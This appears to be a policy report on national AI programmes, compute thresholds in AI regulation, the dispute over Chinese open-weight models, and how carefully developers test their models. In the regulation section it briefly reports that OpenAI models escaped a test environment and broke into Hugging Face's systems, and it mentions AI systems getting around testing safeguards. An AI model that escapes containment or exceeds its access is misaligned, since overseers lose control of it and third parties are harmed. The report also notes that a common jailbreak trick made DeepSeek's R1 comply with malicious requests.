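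Frontier training costs far more. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI computer, uses about 5 megawatts. Britain's public AI computing power had grown roughly tenfold in a year, but British users still lost access to Fable 5, as did users everywhere else.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that want control over inference to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them, since a state can close a download site as easily as an API. They also suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and regularly practising the switch to the home system. A sudden withdrawal of access would then make the service worse without stopping it.

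Their argument is convincing for frontier models but leaves out a large range of mid-level ones. South Korean companies and Swiss universities have trained respectable models for tens of millions of dollars, which many states could afford. For these models, cost matters less than whether training gives a country anything it couldn't get by downloading weights.

### The case for building and the replies to it

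The best argument for a country to train its own models is that control over running existing ones loses value over time, because stored weights fall behind if companies stop publishing better ones or governments restrict them. Lu and colleagues warn of "capability debt": a country that puts off learning to train models finds it harder to catch up later, even if computing gets cheaper. Much of the skill comes from running experiments and seeing them fail.

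Woodward and Rogoyski offer a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its decades-long alliance with the United States. Supporters of national models can fairly say that promises between allies did not satisfy Europe then either. But a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while the big companies replace their language models within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues. A government that trained one model and stopped would soon have an outdated one.

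Learning to train models need not cost much. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, mainly to learn how. It later cut its largest adapted model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region found smaller models cheaper to run. Engineers can also take their skills abroad. Lu and colleagues note that losing one lead engineer can delay a project by months or years, and a state laboratory can rarely match a large firm's pay.

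Protecting confidential data is a weaker reason for a country to train its own model. A hospital can keep its records in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines, no matter who trained it. Singapore's skills agency gets most of this protection with a purchased model, which analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter from a private database inside a controlled system. Training from scratch lets a government know what text went into the model, which matters for some secret work, but few agencies need this.

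Supporting neglected languages is a better reason to spend public money, though most of the money should go on collecting text and building tests. The SEA-LION team found that much of what it wanted to cover, such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers, was not online, so it collected the material in interviews. No large company had much reason to do that. A country can then use such text to adapt an existing model.

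Lu and colleagues also point out that a model affects how people see their history and politics, and that a government using a foreign one gives up some control over that influence. Taiwan's experience with a model that gave China's National Day shows why a government might care. But citizens could reasonably worry about a ministry deciding what a chatbot tells them about history.

A national model might also improve a country's bargaining position, since a customer with an alternative can refuse bad terms, but an open-weight model provides much the same alternative. Some countries have stronger leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the chipmaking machines, materials and memory that the American AI industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea, although it advises against using them as threats. The think tank Chatham House describes another approach, in which a country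 commits itself to one superpower in return for guaranteed access. The June order weakened the case for this approach, because it made no exception for allies and the first exemptions helped American organisations.

Opponents of building a national model worry most about the delay. A government that made its staff wait for one could lose more than it would by depending on foreign models. A national model would also have to compete with services that people already know, since three American companies had 88% of the business market for model APIs in 2025, according to a survey that Lu and colleagues cite. New York City spent more than $600,000 on its own legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. A country that built its own model would still depend on American chips.

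Supporters reply that countries can do both, and that neither Switzerland nor Singapore makes anyone use its national model. That answers the worry about delay but makes the cost harder to justify. If most officials use something else, the benefits have to come from the skills people gain by building the model, the languages it supports and its value in an emergency.

### Four choices for an imagined country

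Lu and colleagues recommend that governments judge their options by control, security, cost, economic effects, available people and machines, fit with local language and law, and how quickly the technology is changing. Their framework gives no overall score, because how much each factor should count depends on the country.

A hypothetical country of 10 million people has $70 million to spend over three years and no public supercomputer. It wants everyday help for 50,000 civil servants. Its tax and health records must by law stay in the country, commercial models handle its minority language badly, and it needs a fallback if foreign suppliers stop providing service. The costs below are rough estimates based on November 2026 rental prices.

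**Buying access.** Suppose each civil servant makes 20 requests a day, with about 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Over 220 working days, that comes to 660 billion input tokens and 110 billion output tokens. At Kimi K3's list prices, the government would pay $3.6 million a year, or about $11 million over three years. The best American models could cost more.

**Running an open-weight model domestically.** Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. Two groups of 64 Nvidia B200s, so that one can take over if the other fails, would cost about $32 million over three years. Fifteen engineers at $150,000 a year would bring the total to about $39 million. A smaller model that ran on 16 chips would cut the chip cost to $4 million.

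AI Singapore adapted an open-weight model to make the 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION, using about 76,000 chip-hours worth about $275,000. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments raise the computing bill to between 1.2 and 4 times the cost of the final run, so a cautious figure is $1.1 million, the top of that range. Adding ten staff, $2 million for collecting text and a second round of training on a newer base model would bring the total to about $9 million. The country would still need machines to run the model.

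**Training from scratch.** The larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $41 million. Experiments could raise that to between $50 million and $165 million, excluding staff. The Allen Institute's smaller Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $4 million, and a similar project would cost perhaps $5 million to $16 million with experiments. The country could afford that, but would probably get a weaker model than ones it could download for free.

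| Choice | Cost over three years | Confidential records | Minority language | If foreign suppliers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access | $11 million | Must not leave the country | Poor | Service ends |
| Run an open-weight model | $39 million | Stay at home | Poor | Keeps working but ages |
| Adapt one | $9 million, plus machines to run it | Stay at home | Good | Keeps working but ages |
| Train one the size of Apertus | $50 million to $165 million, plus staff and machines to run it | Stay at home | Good | Keeps working, and the country can train a successor if it has chips |

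The country should probably combine the first three choices. Together they cost $59 million, and the adapted model can share the machines at home. The country could also save money by moving routine work onto those machines and buying access only for difficult tasks. If the events of June 2026 happened again, the civil servants would notice on Monday morning that the model was worse, but they could keep working.

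The remaining $11 million would pay for tests in the country's own languages and some small training experiments. Lu and colleagues favour such modest early spending because a team learns enough from it to train a larger model later, without the government having to commit to one.

The answer would be different for a country that already owned the chips, as Switzerland did. It decided to train Apertus after the launch of the Alps supercomputer, which has about 11,000 suitable chips. Lu and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as a supplier changing its terms or open-weight models suddenly getting much better or worse.

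### Pooling with other states

None of the four choices would give this country any control over a frontier model. It would need partners for that, and far more money than projects like OpenEuroLLM have pooled so far.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), published within days of the order, sets out a detailed plan for the EU, Canada and Australia to found a single frontier laboratory and run it like a private company. The laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years, mostly public money. More than half would be spent on about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. At their minimum sizes, the EU's seven planned gigafactories would have a fifth as many chips, 600,000 in total.

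Leicht calls these figures informed guesses, and one is already out of date. The plan sets aside about $25 billion to buy roughly half of the coalition's existing AI companies, but by October Mistral and Cohere alone were worth about $50 billion. If the members divided the whole cost by population, the imagined country would owe nearly $10 billion, about 140 times its AI budget.

Leicht thinks governments could borrow the money and that the bigger danger is members leaving. The United States could offer one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls, leaving the rest with less money and less confidence in each other. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. The proposed remedy is for members to hand over most of their contribution at the start, with no way to get it back. This might hold a coalition together once it existed,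 but a finance minister who expected the others to leave would be even less willing to sign. Leicht accepts that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea can't work.

American pressure is a realistic worry. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department would tell partner countries that joining Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target was a new Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter. But Brookings considers the wording broad enough to cover an independent effort by American allies.

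Other proposals cost less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries outside the United States and China could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computers they have, are planning or could soon get. It adds that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. Under an "Airbus for AI" plan in the Taipei Times (2025), named after the European aircraft maker, a shared laboratory would train open-weight base models for anyone to use.

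For a small country, a steady supply of good base models may be worth more than a share in a frontier laboratory. It would fix the main weakness of the cheaper choices, which all depend on other developers continuing to publish. A member that left could not withdraw the published weights from the others. But it could keep using them without paying, as could any country that never joined, so each government would have a good reason to let its neighbours fund the laboratory.

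## Do more developers make AI harder to regulate?

A shared laboratory would give regulators one more developer to supervise. Extra developers make regulation harder mainly when they are close to the frontier and publish their weights. At the end of 2026, a few Chinese start-ups fit that description much better than any national programme does. The laws written for the most dangerous models mostly do not cover national models.

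### How the laws choose which developers to cover

Legislators want to regulate models that could do serious harm, but nobody can measure how much harm a model could do before it exists. They use training compute as a substitute because a developer can calculate it in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text.

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. The lower tier covers roughly those that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce text, images or video. Their providers must write technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which could do harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Providers of upper-tier models must also notify the European Commission,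 test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

A provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is safe despite the amount of compute used to train it. The Commission can also move a smaller model into the upper tier, and says that autonomy or tool use can be the deciding factor for models behind AI agents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU delayed other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

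Open-source models are exempt from some of the lower-tier paperwork. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses this exemption if it charges for commercial use or if its model has systemic risk. Apertus should qualify because it has an Apache licence. Kimi K3 probably would not, because large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

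The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes its provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute. AI Singapore's third SEA-LION model, which added 2.5% to the text Google had used, falls far below that. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with about 10²⁵ FLOP, a company modifying it would need more than 3 × 10²⁴ to become its provider, which is more than SK Telecom used for the whole of A.X K1. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule therefore exempts harmless projects such as SEA-LION, but also people who make a model more dangerous with little compute. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

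California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from publishing a plan, but it would also exempt Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars and no known sales, even if it trained an enormous model.

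New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally defined large developers by how much they spent on computing, but the state has since amended it to follow California's definitions. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute for its main safety duties, and adds tests of how advanced and risky the model is. The government promised not to issue fines for at least a year.

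| Model | Training compute in FLOP | EU's upper tier (10²⁵) | 10²⁶ line in California, New York and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 10²⁵ | Too close to call | Below |
| Kimi K3 | Probably over 10²⁵ | Probably above | Probably below |
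| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for Large 2. Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train K3, but anything over 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than it used for K2, would put the model above the EU's threshold. Pre-training would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, so K3, the leading open-weight model of July 2026, was probably outside the main safety duties in California and South Korea.

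South Korea's law could soon apply to one of the government's own projects. It plans to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to build a frontier model. Even if each chip ran no faster than the older B200s did for SK Telecom, together they would reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months.

### How many models are above the lines

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. The largest firms made 25 of the 33. Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection made two each, and Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. Only four of these models had been announced when EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP as a regulatory threshold in December 2023. The total must be higher by now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that observers expected tens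 of models to pass the threshold within months.

The count above 10²⁶ is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 notable models above that level by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the most aggressive one. The researchers extended past trends in spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and how many developers come close to the leader. They counted a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model.

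By July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that only three models had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, which put it below that threshold. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although its median projection assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold each year. The projection looks too high on public evidence. But the largest firms have mostly stopped publishing their training compute, so the true number of models above the threshold could be 10 or 30 without outsiders being able to tell.

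This secrecy makes enforcement harder, as well as forecasting. A regulator has to rely on what developers tell it or estimate compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the second method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to decide a case like Large 4's.

### Why a fixed threshold ages badly

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time because computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. At the price per FLOP of GPT-3's final training run in 2020, 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $400 million. By late 2026 it cost $50 million to $70 million, which a company like Mistral can afford. A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of them will be unremarkable by then, but the Commission will require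 the same safety work from each provider.

The same threshold also misses more capable models over time, because developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a level of ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. Their full range of five to fourteen months gives between 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴. Even the highest of these figures is below the compute used for A.X K1. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU does not presume it to be risky, yet it scores slightly higher than Grok 4, which used about 50 times the threshold.

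Raising the compute threshold leaves fewer models to supervise but misses more of the capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse. A relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, would keep the number manageable. Epoch AI's median projection is 11 such models in 2030. But developers would not know in advance whether a rule applied to them, and somebody would have to know the size of the largest run. A relative threshold would also have missed Kimi K2.5. The Commission's power to designate a model by its abilities looks more useful, though using it well takes skilled staff. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office has at least 33 models to supervise before it considers any below the current threshold.

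### How more developers could weaken governance

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes a bad decision. Suppose each has a 5% chance, in a given year, of releasing a model that it should have held back. The chance that at least one does so is 23% with five developers and 79% with 30. Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious member of a group decides the outcome for everyone. These figures hold only if developers decide independently and any of them could do the same harm. The second condition fails for most national models, which score far below the leaders. A better count would include only developers within a few months of the frontier, of which there are perhaps ten.

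Agreements between companies have the same weakness. If the American companies all agreed to delay releasing models with a dangerous ability, a Chinese start-up three months behind could still release one. Each company would know this when deciding whether to sign.

If releasing a model's weights turns out to be a mistake, it cannot be undone. In June 2026 the US government got Fable 5 switched off around the world by sending Anthropic a single letter. No official could do that to Kimi K3 now that people have downloaded its weights. Laws that put duties on "the provider" are also much less effective when hundreds of other organisations run and alter the model.

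Governments may also protect companies they have funded. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can do this without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The request had independent support from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts, who also wanted the threshold revised. Still, Mistral's models are among the few European ones above the threshold. Canada faces a more direct conflict of interest, because a strict rule could reduce the value of its stake in Cohere.

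### How they could strengthen it

If one company controlled the best AI, its government could hardly discipline it without losing access to the technology. Competition gives customers and officials other suppliers to turn to, as it did when businesses lost Fable 5. But it also hurries developers, and EU officials have warned that fierce competition leads them to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

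Anyone can examine an open-weight model for flaws and publish what they find without asking its developer. This is an advantage over closed models, whose developers decide who may examine them and how closely. But the weights don't show what text a model was trained on, and finding a dangerous flaw doesn't remove it from copies people already have.

Closed models are not automatically safer, because a developer can create risks without publishing anything. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Uuk's October newsletter, it is unclear how EU enforcement applies to the incident, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on how people run and contain it.

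If more states build models, more officials could also come to understand what they are regulating. When Swiss researchers trained Apertus, they had to work out how to respect website owners' objections, and other regulators can now point to their method. Yet Britain built one of the world's best testing institutes after giving up on a national model. Training models is one way for a state to gain expertise, but paying people to test companies' models seems to work at least as well for safety.

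### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models*, reported that by mid-July 2026 there had been weeks of rumours about White House action against Chinese open models, which American laboratories regarded as essentially stolen. Moonshot then unveiled Kimi K3, and a week later several American officials signalled together that they would act against Chinese AI companies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the government would add some of them to the Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting certain goods to listed organisations without a licence. China was apparently considering its own export limits, which could have covered open-weight models.

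Two groups of companies objected. On 24 July a coalition published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Mistral, Cohere, Arcee and Reflection, but not Anthropic. The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted officials to treat ordinary distillation differently from unlawful copying.

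The letter does not mention China. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

In a separate letter, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the Trump administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Start-ups said these cheap models could replace expensive credits from American providers, according to Politico reporting relayed in AskFuzz's *Microsoft, Nvidia urge US support for open AI models*.

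Companies on every side had commercial interests. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds, and Nvidia sells chips for running them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions, even though OpenAI had signed the first letter. Both companies face price pressure from Chinese models. A company could sincerely support open weights in general and still want limits on Chinese ones, but OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what it wanted from the government.

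Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed a middle course, in which every model, wherever it came from, would have to pass the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could sell it in the United States. This would give Moonshot a reason to improve its safeguards. Like a ban, the rule could be enforced against cloud companies and other visible businesses, but not against somebody running a downloaded copy at home or abroad.

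The security evidence for an urgent ban was also mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in the joint British and American tests, K3 did not gain full control of the target program on any of the 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported no detectable rise between June and September polls in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. But the polls were only three months apart, and a poll of individuals would miss attacks on companies.

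In early August the White House published an AI framework based on voluntary cooperation with developers. It left out open models, which was an early win for their supporters. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The question of Chinese models therefore remained unresolved, and in September the security agencies made their public accusations about distillation.

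Chinese models remained easy to get, and adding more companies to the Entity List might not have changed that. The United States listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. The listing limits what American firms can sell to the company, but it doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Ten months after the listing, Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on one of those models.

### What governments now want to agree on

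Finland and Norway began the latest diplomatic effort on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, including the leaders of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. The EU backs the plan, which would create an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a body called the Technology Stability Board.

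Governments and companies met in Paris in November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), participants promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

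Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It has four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
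- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

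The fourth part will be the hardest to reconcile with open weights, because a developer can't keep a published model away from bad actors. Moonshot could meet the second and third parts without changing its business, but a strict reading of the fourth would end that business. The G20 includes the United States, China, South Korea, India, France and Canada, so nearly every country with an important developer would be represented, though the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Switzerland are not members. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

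A national programme doesn't seem to stop a government from joining such efforts. France hosted the November meeting, and Canada endorsed the declaration a few weeks after agreeing to buy its stake in Cohere. But these promises were easy to make, because the most demanding tests are for models more powerful than Mistral's or Cohere's. France was less willing to accept the EU threshold, which did affect a French company. A government can therefore support rules for frontier models while resisting rules for its own developers, but this will be harder if its programme succeeds and those developers reach the frontier.

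Many other governments want AI programmes for reasons that have little to do with safety. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on research and a June 2026 workshop, found that debates about sovereignty rarely focus on shared catastrophic risks. Governments worry more about dependence and market power, and the suspension of Fable 5 strengthened that concern. The memo suggests that the United States could offer reliable access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. Countries with something to trade, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, might get good terms. But few governments now trust an American promise of access, and a country with a usable model of its own has less need for one.

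## How carefully do smaller and state-backed developers test their models?

A safety commitment given in return for access means little if the developer doesn't test its models. Published evidence suggests that most smaller developers test far less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, especially for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a network. Size doesn't fully explain how careful developers are, though. xAI, one of the largest firms, scores below a Beijing start-up on safety, and a few public projects disclose more about their training data than almost all companies.

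### Two scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades into a score out of 4.3.

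| Company | Score | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Own safety framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed | Published | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Signed | Published | Declined |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Signed | None | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Not signed | None | No public position |
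| xAI | 0.65 | Signed | Published | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not signed | None | No public position |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Signed | None | Signed |

The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. It left out Moonshot, Cohere, every South Korean developer and every public laboratory. Its findings on smaller developers therefore come only from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

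The scores measure disclosure as much as testing, because the institute can't see tests that a company doesn't disclose, and neither Mistral nor DeepSeek answered its questionnaire. The institute's own views also affect the scores slightly, since two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the questionnaire and for endorsing the institute's statement against building superintelligence. But information sharing was the only area that Mistral didn't fail, so these two indicators can't explain why Mistral came last.

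Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only disclosure. Researchers give a company one point for each of 100 items it properly discloses, such as a model's size and the origin of its data. The average for 13 companies in December 2025 was 41, down 17 points in a year, partly because the researchers made the test harder. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, it shares nothing about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduces them.

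Mistral lost 37 points, more than any other company. It had prepared its own report for the previous edition but not for this one, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. AI21 Labs, the Israeli start-up that built Jurassic-1, rose from fourth in 2023 to first among the six companies included in all three editions, so a small company can evidently be open. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored best, perhaps because their customers ask more questions.

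This index also has large gaps. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists no models from Cohere, Z.ai, Moonshot, South Korea or any public project.

### What four developers tested

A developer can test whether its model refuses a harmful request, or whether the model could carry it out. The second test matters more for open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 this way by having nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe the model for weapons knowledge, and by testing versions without trained refusals. Anthropic could not be confident that the model was below the company's danger threshold for known weapons, so it kept stronger protections.

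The Swiss team behind Apertus tested most thoroughly for a legal risk, that the model would copy text it was trained on. The team planted passages from old books in the training text, repeated some up to 128 times, and checked whether the finished model could recite them. The model did no better on the repeated passages than on text it had never seen, which is good evidence that the team's method against copying works. The team also ran standard tests for toxic and biased answers. It does not appear to have published tests comparable to Anthropic's of whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

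In South Korea, LG AI Research tested K-EXAONE, its first entry in the national contest, on safety questions it had written itself, and reported a high score. The questions cover general human values, social harms, topics that are sensitive in Korea and future risks from AI. The test is useful because foreign tests would miss many of the Korean topics, but LG also did the scoring, and the questions mainly test what the model will say rather than what it can do.

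DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety assessment until September, in the journal *Nature*. DeepSeek rated R1 about as safe as an older version of GPT-4o, and safer with a filter added. It also acknowledged that users could trick the model into producing plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. That month CAISI, the American testing body, reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. For the newer V4, the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of biological, chemical or cyber risks.

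Mistral has run some of the tests that Anthropic uses to look for danger, but it presents the results as selling points. When it launched the preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it announced that the model had solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. In Anthropic's risk assessments, Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a slightly smaller set. The exercises have become too easy to show differences between the best models, so Large 4 may still be well behind them. Z.ai likewise reported GLM-5's score on a test of finding software flaws as a measure of ability, without discussing risk.

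As a sensible precaution, Mistral held back Large 4's weights for about three weeks while security companies, chosen partners and unnamed state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and Nolan reports that its score on a test of coding agents rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers received the updates, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published.

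Mistral's record on everyday harms is mixed. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates an older model "Very Good" on a French-language test covering hazards from defamation to weapons. That rating is for the model with a filter that checks its answers, and people who run the weights themselves can leave the filter out. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks.

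### Where public projects do better

The developers of Apertus and the Allen Institute's Olmo have published enough for outsiders to rebuild or search much of the models' training data and check whether it includes dangerous documents, private emails or test answers. Training data remains one of the least documented subjects among the 13 companies in the transparency index. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney also scored zero on disclosure of basic facts about their models, such as size.

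Releasing weights doesn't guarantee this kind of openness. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were in the bottom half. Public laboratories have less reason to hide their data, since they want others to build on their work and have no product to protect.

The Apertus team also published a charter of the values it wanted the model to follow. Of the nine companies in the safety index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a detailed account of how their models should behave. Such documents let other researchers test a model knowing what its developer intended, but they don't replace tests for dangerous abilities.

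### Who signed, and who kept to it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. A framework sets out which severe risks a developer looks for and which results would make it add protections or stop. The signatories included Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and the state's Technology Innovation Institute.

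By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had a recognised framework, including Cohere, Naver and G42 but not Mistral, Z.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute. The frameworks vary a good deal. Naver promised to assess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their abilities grew sixfold. Cohere concentrated on problems for business customers, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Naver was the only one of the five original teams in South Korea's contest to have signed.

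The EU's code of practice is more detailed. CSET notes that the AI Act is vague about what its safety duties mean in practice, and the code's safety chapter spells them out. *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks that signatories must manage by default: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

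In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 at the start, so a few have since merged, withdrawn or dropped off for other reasons. None of the leading Chinese or South Korean developers is on the list.

Mistral could sign the code without having a framework because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Mistral labels both Large 3 and its Medium models simply as "General Purpose AI Model". The Seoul promise had no compute threshold, so the lack of a framework is harder to defend under that promise.

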